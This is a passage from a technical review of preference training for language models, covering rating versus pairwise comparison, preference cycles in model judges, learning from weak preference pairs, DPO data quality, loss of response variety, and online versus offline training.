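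The most direct test of the two formats comes from machine translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler had 16 students rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compare the same translations in pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

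| | Five-point ratings | Ratings adjusted for each rater's habits | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The students found comparing slightly easier than rating. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing, but there were so few raters that this difference could be chance. They did not agree with one another any more than when rating. Adjusting for some raters being harsher than others improved the ratings, but no such adjustment was available for comparisons. A reward model trained on the adjusted ratings was also more accurate than one trained on comparisons, as measured against human reference translations. The study is small, but it gives little support to the idea that comparisons are more reliable than ratings.

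Model judges may have even more trouble with pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features to responses that a judge liked but that were unrelated to quality. This flipped about 35% of the judge's pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of its absolute scores. Seeing two responses side by side apparently makes an irrelevant difference between them more noticeable. Model judges also tend to favour a response because it appears first or second, and this position bias cannot arise when the judge sees only one response.

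### How often preferences form cycles

If cycles almost never occur, much of the case for Nash learning has little practical importance. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted cycles by having a model judge three other models' answers to the same instructions. They presented each pair of answers to the judge in both orders and averaged the results.

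With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 4% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models clearly differed in quality, and 8.5% did when they were closely matched. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% throughout. A judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles probably reflect an inability to tell the answers apart. Position bias contributed to the cycles but did not explain all of them. Judging each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's position bias more than choosing an order at random did. Rewording the prompt was less useful, and *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvement from six prompt templates as limited.

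Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. If choices come from a single ordering with random noise, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A should beat C at least 70% of the time. They asked the models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Nearly all the models violated the rule more than noise would allow, even with the wording and order held fixed. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

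A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the models' choices better than one ordering did. The researchers take this as a sign that models have absorbed the differing values of many people. That may be true of the moral dilemmas, where human judgements also looked like a mixture of two or three orderings. But confusion can produce the same pattern, since fitting some models' choices about half-lives or city populations took four or more orderings, even though these questions have correct answers.

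Comparable cycle rates for people judging language-model responses are hard to find. Measuring one requires judgements on all three pairings of three responses to the same prompt, preferably from many people, but most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

### The defence of a single score

The practical argument for a reward model is that it needs fewer evaluations. Scoring 16 responses takes 16, while comparing every pair would take 120.

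A single score loses little accuracy if cycles are as rare as GPT-4-Turbo's. When three responses form a cycle, a ranking gets two of the three pairs right. So if 4% to 8.5% of triples are cycles, the best ranking is wrong on only 1–3% of pairs because of them. Labellers ordinarily disagree many times more often than that, and a single score handles random errors by averaging over them. Cycles may also cancel out over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged across instructions. When they ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking had a 96.4% correlation with one based on human votes, compared with 95.0% for win rates against a fixed opponent.

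This is a good answer to the objection from cycles, at least where judges resemble GPT-4-Turbo. It does not address the case of the six people who slightly prefer A and the four who strongly prefer B. A model trained to maximise a score that correctly predicts A will win 60% of new comparisons still gives A, the response that does less good overall. A more accurate reward model would only make that outcome more certain. To avoid it, developers would need different data, such as several comparisons from each person or some measure of how much each choice matters to them.

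## Does preference training take a model beyond its training data?

Preference training could take a model beyond its training data by making its responses better than those in the data, or by making them unlike anything in the data. Either can happen without the other. A summariser that learned to copy the right sentences would write good summaries with nothing new in them, and a model could also write nonsense of a kind not found in its data.

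### Summaries that people preferred to the references

Stiennon and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that preference training can take a model beyond the quality of its training data. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained models whose summaries labellers preferred to the human references. Labellers also scored individual summaries out of seven. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation roughly matched the references, with full marks for 20% of its summaries compared with 23% of the references. The larger preference-trained model, which was the same size, scored well above both, with full marks for 45%.

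But the judges came from the same pool as the labellers who supplied the comparisons, so part of the gap could come from training the model on one group's tastes. The labellers usually agreed with the researchers, but this offers limited reassurance because the researchers had trained them to agree.

The researchers also tried the Reddit-trained models on news articles without further training. The larger preference-trained model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. The reward model also transferred, agreeing with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

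This makes it unlikely that the model had only learned tricks that work on Reddit posts. It doesn't address the objection about the judges, because the news evaluation used the same kind of labeller. A better test would use people who weren't involved in the project, or a measure that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether readers of a summary can answer questions about the post.

### A failure with poems and tunes

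Having the same judge throughout does not guarantee success. Between November 2019 and January 2020, the independent researcher Gwern applied OpenAI's released code to a small version of GPT-2 that wrote poetry and music. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes 23 rounds of sampling, rating and training, with about 7,400 ratings in total. When Gwern then compared samples blind, the preference-trained model won 93 of 210 comparisons (44%), close enough to half that the difference could be chance.

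Some of the trouble came from a rule meant for English prose, which gave a fixed penalty to any sample without a full stop in the expected place. The tunes were in ABC notation, which writes music as text and rarely uses full stops, so every tune got the same score and the model could learn nothing until Gwern removed the rule.

Gwern mainly suspected that there were too few ratings, since some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks had needed up to 60,000. Judging a tune may also be harder to learn than judging a summary, but one person's experiment with a small model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The training did seem to reduce repetition and to work better for music than for poetry.

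### Preferring three headings to two

A summariser that beats its references may not have beaten all its training data, because the comparisons also included summaries from several models, some better than the references. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed this complication by using chosen responses that were no better than what the model could already write. They hypothesise that the difference between two weak responses can still show the model which way to improve.

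The researchers' simplest test defined quality as the number of sections with bold headings in a response, an arbitrary measure that a program can count exactly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote 5.9 such sections on average. They trained copies of it, by imitation or with DPO, on responses with known numbers of sections.

| Training | Sections in imitated or chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections written afterwards |
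|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Imitating three-section responses made the model write fewer sections. Training it to prefer the same responses to two-section ones raised the number to 81.1, far more than in any response in the pairs. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left the model almost unchanged, so the increase came from the difference within each pair and not from DPO itself. Imitation can also overshoot its examples. Imitating nine-section responses produced 24.6 sections, though those responses already had more sections than the model usually wrote.

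Geng and colleagues report that the model produced a response with 81 headings, turning nearly every word into one. The preference pairs had taught it to add sections but not when to stop. A score that keeps rising with the number of sections fits the pairs perfectly, and so does one that peaks at three sections and then falls. No pair compared three sections with four, so nothing in the data favoured the second score.

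A rough calculation shows that a small reward per section can produce such a leap. Suppose that the number of sections follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, with a mean of 5.9, and that each extra section adds a fixed amount to the score. The KL-penalised optimum is then another Poisson distribution, whose mean is larger by a factor of exp(amount/β). Reaching 81.1 requires a factor of 13.7, which at β = 0.1 takes only 0.26 points per section. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.26 points means that three sections beat two only 57% of the time. In the labels, three beat two every time, so further training would still increase the reward per section.

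### Weak pairs for a stronger model

Benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following provide more useful evidence. Many of them have right answers, which avoids most of the problem of training and testing on the same people's tastes.

Geng and colleagues removed every response in UltraFeedback that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained two Llama models on the rest. Imitating the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with imitation and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

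In a stricter version, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses itself and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than the model's own work. Training the larger model to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate them lowered the average to 62.7, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the hypothesis predicts both the gain and the drop from reversing the pairs.

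The largest test began from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through imitation but not preference training. The developers' preference data, the Tülu 3 data, covered 271,000 prompts. They used strong models with up to 72 billion parameters to write responses and GPT-4o to score them, and annotation cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used a small model to write every chosen response and a smaller one from the same family to write every rejected response, without checking which was better.

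| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average of the 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

(The averages cover 11 benchmarks. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.)

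The best cheap dataset matched the expensive one. The result also held for another open model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the cheap recipe and to 54.8 with its developers' data.

A model that is weak on average can still be strong at a particular task. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, while the Tülu model scored 31.2. The Tülu model's rise to 42.6 after training may only have moved it part of the way towards the score of a better model it was learning from. School maths with the Llama pairs is a fairer test. The model that wrote the chosen responses solved 75.7% of the problems and the Tülu model solved 76.0%, yet training on the pairs raised the Tülu model's score to 81.5%. Similarly, the Qwen pairs raised its score for following precise instructions from 71.3 to 78.6, although the model that wrote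 the chosen responses scored only 64.0. In these two cases, the trained model did better than both the model it started from and the one it learned from.

### How two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation in a much simpler setting. The student is a classifier that sorts points into two classes, using a list of numbers as its weights. There is a correct list, and under their assumptions a classifier's error rate is just the angle between its list and the correct one, divided by 180°. A preference pair consists of the answers that two teachers give for the same point, with the stronger teacher's answer always labelled as chosen. When the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. When they disagree, the pair pushes the student towards the stronger teacher's answer. On average, the student's list moves in the direction

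stronger teacher's list − weaker teacher's list

after scaling both lists to the same length.

Suppose the student is 37° from the correct list, so it gets about 80% of points right. The teachers are 60° and 72.5° away, and get 67% and 60% right. If both teachers are wrong in the same direction, subtracting the weaker from the stronger removes most of their shared error, and the difference points only 24° from the correct list. Moving the student the right distance in that direction raises its accuracy to 88%, well above either teacher's. Imitating the stronger teacher would eventually lower it to 67%.

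The benefit is much smaller if the teachers' errors have nothing in common. The difference then points 81° from the correct list, and the student can gain only about a tenth of a percentage point before it gets worse. If training never stops, it ends up at 55%. Geng and colleagues' theorem accordingly guarantees an improvement only for a suitable amount of training. The guarantee holds with high probability for most pairs of teachers of unequal strength, when there are enough dimensions. The model with 81 headings is an extreme case of too much training.

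This is only a possible explanation of the effect, because a language model is not a linear classifier. It still gives a reason to take both responses in a pair from the same model family, since related models probably share many of their mistakes.

### How good must the chosen responses be?

Other experiments that start from the same model seem to support the opposite conclusion. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and that the rejected ones matter much less.

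They gave each UltraFeedback prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst, and trained the Tülu model on different combinations of these responses. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model judges the answers and the scores are corrected for length. Before this training, the model scored 12.7.

When the worst response was always the rejected one, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved from second-worst to best. When the best response was always the chosen one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response was rejected. In another experiment, improving the chosen responses while keeping a similar gap between chosen and rejected responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4.

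Imitation is a useful control. If a model does as well by copying the chosen responses as by comparing them with rejected ones, it has learned from the texts, not from the comparison. The table shows results for the same set of best responses.

| Training on the best responses | AlpacaEval 2 | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) | TruthfulQA | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
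| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Imitation | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, rejecting the model's own new responses | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, rejecting the worst response | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Imitation and DPO gave nearly the same results when the rejected responses came from the model itself as it trained. Pan and colleagues prove that this should happen when β is small, because the DPO step is then roughly an imitation step plus a pull towards the starting model. Swamy and colleagues found a similar cancellation in self-play fine-tuning. Imitation accounted for almost all of the gain in chat quality.

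But the last row differs by three to five points on general knowledge, instructions and truthfulness. The chosen responses are the same as in the imitation row, so the comparison with bad responses must have added something on those tests. Pan and colleagues emphasise the similarity between the middle rows, which fits the chat scores but understates what the comparison added on the other tests.

Their theory can also explain how a model might surpass its chosen responses. They show that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, DPO's optimum is

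p(y) ∝ p_start(y) × [p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y)]^(1/β)

In the bread question, the starting model gives the vague answer A, the brief answer B and the detailed answer C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the rejected answers come from this model and the chosen ones are somewhat better, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, then at β = 1 the formula returns exactly the chosen distribution. The trained model's average score is therefore 0.8, the same as that of the chosen data.

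At β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the ratios are raised to the tenth power. C is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, so its starting probability is multiplied by 1,024. The model then gives C 95% of the time and scores 1.95 on average. This is much better than either set of answers, even though both sets are mediocre and the difference between them is modest. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, such an improvement is possible if the best answers appear at least occasionally and are relatively more common among the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues nevertheless say that one can't reasonably expect DPO's output to be much better than the chosen responses.

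The formula cannot explain the 81 headings, though, because no response in the pairs had that many. The network must have carried a feature of the judged responses over to new ones. A network's weights affect many responses at once, so a DPO step can change the probability of a response absent from the comparisons, as happened with the headings. Pan and colleagues also have a theorem that such a response keeps the same probability, but this can't be true in general of these networks.

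Much of the apparent conflict with Geng and colleagues comes from what each group varied and measured. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing Qwen models of seven sizes. They found that performance rose with the gap in quality up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly beyond that point, where a wider gap would add little. (The two groups scored responses with different models, so their gaps aren't directly comparable.)

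Both groups found that very weak chosen responses are less useful. They disagree about the value of improving chosen responses that are already as good as the starting model's. Geng and colleagues found that further improvements hardly changed their average across 11 benchmarks. Pan and colleagues found that better responses brought large gains on AlpacaEval 2, but gains of only about one to three points on knowledge, instruction following and maths for pairs with a large gap. Better examples probably help more with how a chat answer reads than with whether it is right.

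Neither result shows that preference training works with any difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues found that training the Tülu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made Tülu worse. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during this training, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues described. When both responses are much better than anything the model being trained writes, making either one less likely may discourage good behaviour.

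Training the Tülu model to prefer Pan and colleagues' second-worst responses to the worst still doubled its chat score, from 12.7 to 25.8. The gain could have come from the difference between two bad responses, or the second-worst responses could simply have been better chat answers than the model's own. Training the model to imitate the second-worst responses would help to settle this, but Pan and colleagues reported imitation only for the best responses.

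### New wording and new ideas

All of this concerns quality. Novelty is harder to define, because a response can be new in its wording, in its ideas, or in requiring an ability the model rarely showed before.

Most long texts that a model writes appear nowhere else, even if it was trained only by imitation, so counting new texts reveals little. Looking for passages that also appear in existing text is more informative. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures the linguistic creativity of models by systematically attributing their text to text on the web. Comparing this overlap before and after preference training shows whether the training has made a model's wording more or less derivative.

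Overlap with web text doesn't show whether a response's ideas are derivative. An old joke has little overlap if it is reworded, and a new proof has a lot if it uses standard textbook phrases. Low overlap isn't a sign of quality either, since a response with a heading on nearly every word would share few long passages with human writing.

Preference training can also make a model's wording less original if judges prefer it that way. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copied sentences, and training on such comparisons does not reward a model for finding new ways to say the same thing.

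### What happens to variety

Variety and novelty are separate, because a model that gives the same answer every time may still give a very original one. But a model that varies its answers less will produce fewer different ideas, so a user who asks again is less likely to get a new one.

Under the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, variety can increase at first as the penalty weakens, then shrink as the scores begin to dominate. In the bread example, two answers from the starting model are the same 46% of the time. At β = 1, this falls to 34%, because training has raised the probability of two answers that were less common than A. At β = 0.5, it rises to 51%, and without a penalty it is 100%.

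In real training, responses tend to become less varied. Cao and colleagues, whose role-play method compares responses within a group, counted how many clusters of similar meaning the responses formed.

| | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.28 | 4.08 | 3.53 |
| PPO | 1.54 | 1.97 | 1.60 |
| GRPO | 1.98 | 2.39 | 1.39 |
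| Cao and colleagues' method, with a reward for variety | 2.27 | 3.02 | 2.04 |

PPO roughly halved the number of clusters in every model. The reward for variety reversed part of this drop, but the models were still less varied than before PPO.

Variety in wording and variety in meaning didn't always fall together. PPO eliminated more than half of the largest model's clusters but reduced the proportion of distinct two-word sequences only from 0.67 to 0.61, so a measure based only on wording would have missed most of the change. In the smallest model, by contrast, GRPO cut that proportion from 0.60 to 0.20, so the phrasing itself became repetitive.

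In Cao and colleagues' experiments, greater variety came with lower scores on other measures. When they kept the variety reward but replaced the pairwise comparisons with ordinary scores, the largest model's responses formed 7.67 clusters, more than twice as many as before training. But the responses stayed in character much less well, scoring 4.22 compared with 4.99 for the full method, which used both the variety reward and pairwise comparisons. Adding the variety reward to the comparisons raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27, but lowered the general quality of the answers from 2.81 to 2.60.

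These experiments used small models playing characters, with a language model as the judge, so the amounts may not carry over to large assistants, though Cao and colleagues describe the narrowing as a general tendency of reinforcement learning. Counting clusters also measures only how a model's responses differ from one another. Checking whether an idea is new to the world requires searching for it outside those responses.

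### An experiment to separate selection from new ability

The gains from weak pairs are consistent with the view that preference training only selects among what a model can already write, because a benchmark score usually reflects one answer per problem. Suppose that a model's usual answer to a problem is wrong, but that it finds the right one in 30% of samples. If training raises this to 60%, the model may now get the problem right on the benchmark, even though ten samples from the original model would have included a correct answer 97% of the time. The 5.5 points that the Tülu model gained on school maths could all have come from problems like this.

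Zhao and colleagues make the question testable by using a threshold to tell expansion from reshaping. They also track attrition, in which behaviour that was common enough to meet the threshold drops below it. The same run can cause both expansion and attrition. The loss of clusters in role-play suggests attrition, but it doesn't show whether other behaviour rose above the threshold.

An experiment to settle the question would be simpler if it applied the threshold to whole solutions. Researchers would start with problems whose solutions a program can check, written after the model's pretraining data was collected so that the model could not have memorised them. They would sample the starting model 100,000 times on each problem and keep the problems it never solved. For each of these, they could be 95% confident that the model's success rate was below about 3 in 100,000. A thousand problems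 would take 100 million samples, so the experiment would suit a small model and short answers.

They would then build preference pairs from weak models, as Geng and colleagues did, after checking that those models couldn't solve the reserved problems either. The pairs would use other problems. Four copies of the starting model would receive different training:

- DPO on the pairs.
- Imitation of the chosen responses alone.
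- DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed.
- Imitation of the starting model's own best responses, as ranked by a reward model fitted to the pairs.

The last copy represents selection. The researchers would compare the copies at similar KL divergences from the starting model, so that none had an advantage just because it had moved further.

If the DPO copy improved only on problems that the starting model sometimes solved, selection would be enough to explain the gain. If a copy trained to imitate the chosen responses did just as well on the reserved problems, the gain would be due to the texts rather than the comparisons. If the copy trained on its own best responses did as well, the model could have improved by learning from a selection of its own output. The researchers would also need to sample each trained copy heavily on the problems that the starting model could solve, since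 a copy might gain some abilities and lose others.

The strongest evidence for new ability would be a DPO copy that solved reserved problems one time in ten while the other copies still failed. That would be more than 3,000 times the starting model's success rate. Choosing the best of 16 samples could raise that rate to at most about 5 in 10,000, even with a perfect judge. No practical amount of selection would have found the solutions, though a sceptic could still say that the starting model could already produce them, with a probability too low to detect.

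## Must the judged responses come from the model being trained?

Geng and colleagues improved the Tülu model using pairs of responses written by two other models, so preference training can work without judging the trained model's own responses. It may still work better when those responses are judged. Researchers call training offline if it uses a fixed set of judged pairs, and online if a judge compares new responses sampled from the model as it changes.

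The judge is often a reward model fitted to the original pairs, so using it to score newly sampled responses adds no human judgements. If preference training only fits judgements, this extra sampling and scoring should not improve the model. Any improvement would mean that searching for better responses matters as well as fitting the judgements.

By 2024, several groups, including Tang and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues, had found that online training outperformed offline training. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that these comparisons differed in the preference data they used. Tajwar and colleagues' judge had learned from a large outside collection of preferences, so online training could be expected to do better. Tang and colleagues used only one fixed dataset, which makes the advantage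 harder to explain.

### Same judgements, same loss

Swamy and colleagues studied the harder case using the Reddit posts and human comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation project. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models. For the offline version, they ran DPO on about 93,000 pairs. For the online version, they first fitted a reward model to the same pairs, starting from the same imitation-trained model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and they ran DPO with the top summary as chosen and the bottom one as rejected. To minimise other differences, they used the same loss, settings and number of training steps for both versions.

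GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written references on 600 posts. The table shows how often each model won, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the pairs | 52.2% | |
| Online DPO, starting from the imitation-trained model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
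| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training beat offline DPO by about six points at both sizes. For the smaller model, a second pass over the original pairs added 2.5 points, while an online round instead added 9.6. A win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about two points, so the gaps are consistent but not enormous. The researchers had also tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results, so it was not a weak baseline.

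GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to explain the result either, because the online round also improved on offline DPO on a measure that combines fit to the original data with closeness to the starting model. The round was a mild form of online training, since the model wrote all its summaries beforehand and did not write new ones as it changed.

### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap and found evidence against five, though they concede that these five are hard to rule out completely.

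Tang and colleagues concluded that feedback is more useful on responses that the model is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since the labels on the new responses come from a reward model fitted to the old ones. They point out that one could in principle calculate the optimal language model from that reward model without sampling anything. But the calculation would have to cover every possible summary, so sampling could still be the only practical method.

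Another explanation is that offline training fails to keep the model close to its starting point. Song, Swamy and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that, for this reason, methods such as DPO need better coverage than online methods. Coverage is how well the compared responses represent those the best model would give. But adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap with online methods, and a variant called SimPO does well without any explicit term to keep the model close to its starting point.

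Swamy and colleagues add that their offline and online versions used the same form of regularisation. This point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's loss restrains the model only through the responses it trains on. Those were the model's own in the online version and came from a mixture of sources in the offline one.

Offline training might also face a harder optimisation problem, although it is unclear why it should when both versions use the same loss and the same number of examples. One possibility is that redundant examples make a solution easier to find, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even if the first squares already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers had the model summarise the posts from the imitation stage as well, which nearly tripled the data that the reward model labelled, but the win rate barely changed. Additional redundant examples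 had therefore stopped helping, though those in the first batch could still have made a solution easier to find.

The best public reward models are trained on a wider mix of data than is usual for offline DPO, and perhaps reward models are better at using varied data. To test whether this explained the benefit of online training, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the imitation-trained model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the better one. An online round after offline DPO still raised the win rate, so the benefit doesn't depend on varied data.

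However, online training that started from the imitation-trained model now only matched offline DPO, whereas it had previously led by six points. The researchers find this unsurprising, because both versions were now learning from the same model's samples. The result suggests that part of the original gap came from the source of the offline responses. This evidence is confounded, though, because the researchers had also replaced the human labels with labels from GPT-4o, which also did the final evaluation.

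Finally, reward models may generalise better than language models to unfamiliar responses, as Tajwar and colleagues' account implies. Swamy and colleagues compared three judges built from the same network. A reward model with its own final layer predicted held-out human choices best. A model that scored a summary by adding up its token log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implied score did worst. The order was the same when each judge picked the best of many new samples. The reward model did generalise better, but that doesn't explain why it was already better on familiar summaries.

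### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that learning to judge responses well is easier than learning to write good ones, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. A reward model scores a complete response, but a language model has to choose each token by considering everything that could follow it.

The bread question shows the difference. Answer A begins with "Bread", and answers B and C begin with "Your". Their scores are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose there is no starting model to stay close to, only a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The best logit for a token is then the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all the answers that continue from it:

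logit of "Bread" = ln(e^0) = 0

logit of "Your" = ln(e^1 + e^2) = 2.31

"Your" has a higher logit than "Bread" because it leads to two better answers, not because it is a better word. In a real summary, this sum covers a vast number of continuations at every token. A model trained with DPO has to learn these sums directly from the comparisons, whereas the reward model never has to learn them.

In principle, the same network could represent either function, so the explanation also depends on neural networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. A good deal of evidence shows that they do, although researchers disagree about why. The reward model then learns a fairly simple rule, and online training is limited to language models that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO searches a much larger set. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct fitting would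 give the same result as the two-stage method if it were limited to the same set and the second stage found the exact optimum. They know of no practical way to impose this limit except by training a reward model first.

Their main evidence that judging summaries is relatively simple comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the summarising model picked the best of several samples almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was not noticeably better. This fits the explanation, but noisy labels could produce the same result. If labellers often disagree about which summary is better, a larger reward model may have little more to learn from their labels.

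The researchers also predicted that the advantage would disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing, and tried two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, the writer has little to plan. An online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%.
- **Matching a hidden reference.** The researchers scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a human summary that the model could not see. A perfect judge would need to know the text of every reference, and a writer who knew that could simply copy it. The average score went from 0.354 to 0.352 after an online round, and to 0.358 after a second offline pass.

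Both results matched the predictions, but the second has another obvious explanation. A reward model that can't see the reference probably ranks summaries badly, and bad rankings would remove the benefit of online training whatever caused that benefit. The preferred explanation also doesn't fit well with the tie in the experiment labelled by GPT-4o, since judging was presumably still easier than writing there.

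If the explanation is right, enough comparisons should close the gap, because they would determine the best writer as well as the best judge. The researchers trained on progressively smaller fractions of the data and found that the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best writer. That is possible, but they did not have the much larger datasets needed to test the prediction.

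This is the best-supported explanation of the gap so far, but the evidence comes from small Pythia models and variations on one summarisation task. The researchers expect larger gaps on tasks that require long-range planning, so experiments on those tasks would be a useful test of the explanation.

### Can offline training borrow the judge?

If the advantage comes from having a separate judge, offline training might use one without sampling new responses. Zhang and colleagues tried this on dialogue data from Anthropic. They trained a "golden" reward model to stand in for human preferences, so that they knew the true preference probabilities. The golden model labelled the original pairs, the methods being tested learned from those labels, and the golden model then evaluated the results.

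They compared offline DPO with iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, a fitted reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the language model on that pair. This repeats with the updated model. Iterative DPO did better. The fitted reward model also estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implied scores did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses.

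A further test supports the idea that DPO chooses from a larger set of functions. The researchers flipped preference labels at random, so there was no real preference to learn. Under the same training settings, DPO's implicit reward model memorised the labels, while the separate reward model stayed at chance accuracy.

Their offline method, Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), uses the reward model to soften the labels. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain, so widening the gap between the two responses' implied rewards always lowers the loss. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response only a 60% chance of winning. If DP3O uses that probability as the label, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, and any wider gap raises it. Averaging the probability with the original label gives a target of 80%, and the loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.39.

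The table shows results for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the imitation-trained model and one against the chosen responses in the data.

| Method | Original labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time with original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
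| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closes only about half the gap to iterative DPO, though Zhang and colleagues call the two comparable. DP3O trains on the original responses, so that half doesn't require new ones. Sampling new responses may account for the rest, or iterative DPO may make better use of the same judge.

The results with flipped labels show a drawback of relying on that judge. Noise makes the reward model less accurate, and iterative DPO turns the reward model's uncertain predictions into definite labels. At 45% noise, iterative training left the model much worse than before, while DP3O still had a small lead over ordinary DPO.

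### How coverage can improve during training

So far, the reward model has learned only from the original judgements. If someone also judges the new responses, online training can help in a second way, because the model can produce more informative comparisons as it improves.

Suppose the judges of the bread question care only about whether an answer includes a test for the yeast, as C does. The starting model gives C one time in ten, so only 18% of random pairs contain C and another answer. Only those pairs are informative about this preference. If a first round of training makes C three times as common, 42% of random pairs from the trained model are informative. If the starting model had given C one time in a thousand, only 0.2% of its pairs would have been informative.

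Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much responses vary in each relevant feature under the best model and under the model that supplies the responses. Their coefficient C (unrelated to answer C) is the largest ratio of the first variance to the second, across all features and combinations of features. A higher C means worse coverage. For the yeast test, the variance is 0.09 when the answer has a probability of 0.1, and 0.22 at the optimum for β = 0.5, where its probability is 0.66, which gives a ratio of 2.5. If the starting probability were one in a thousand, the ratio would be about 225.

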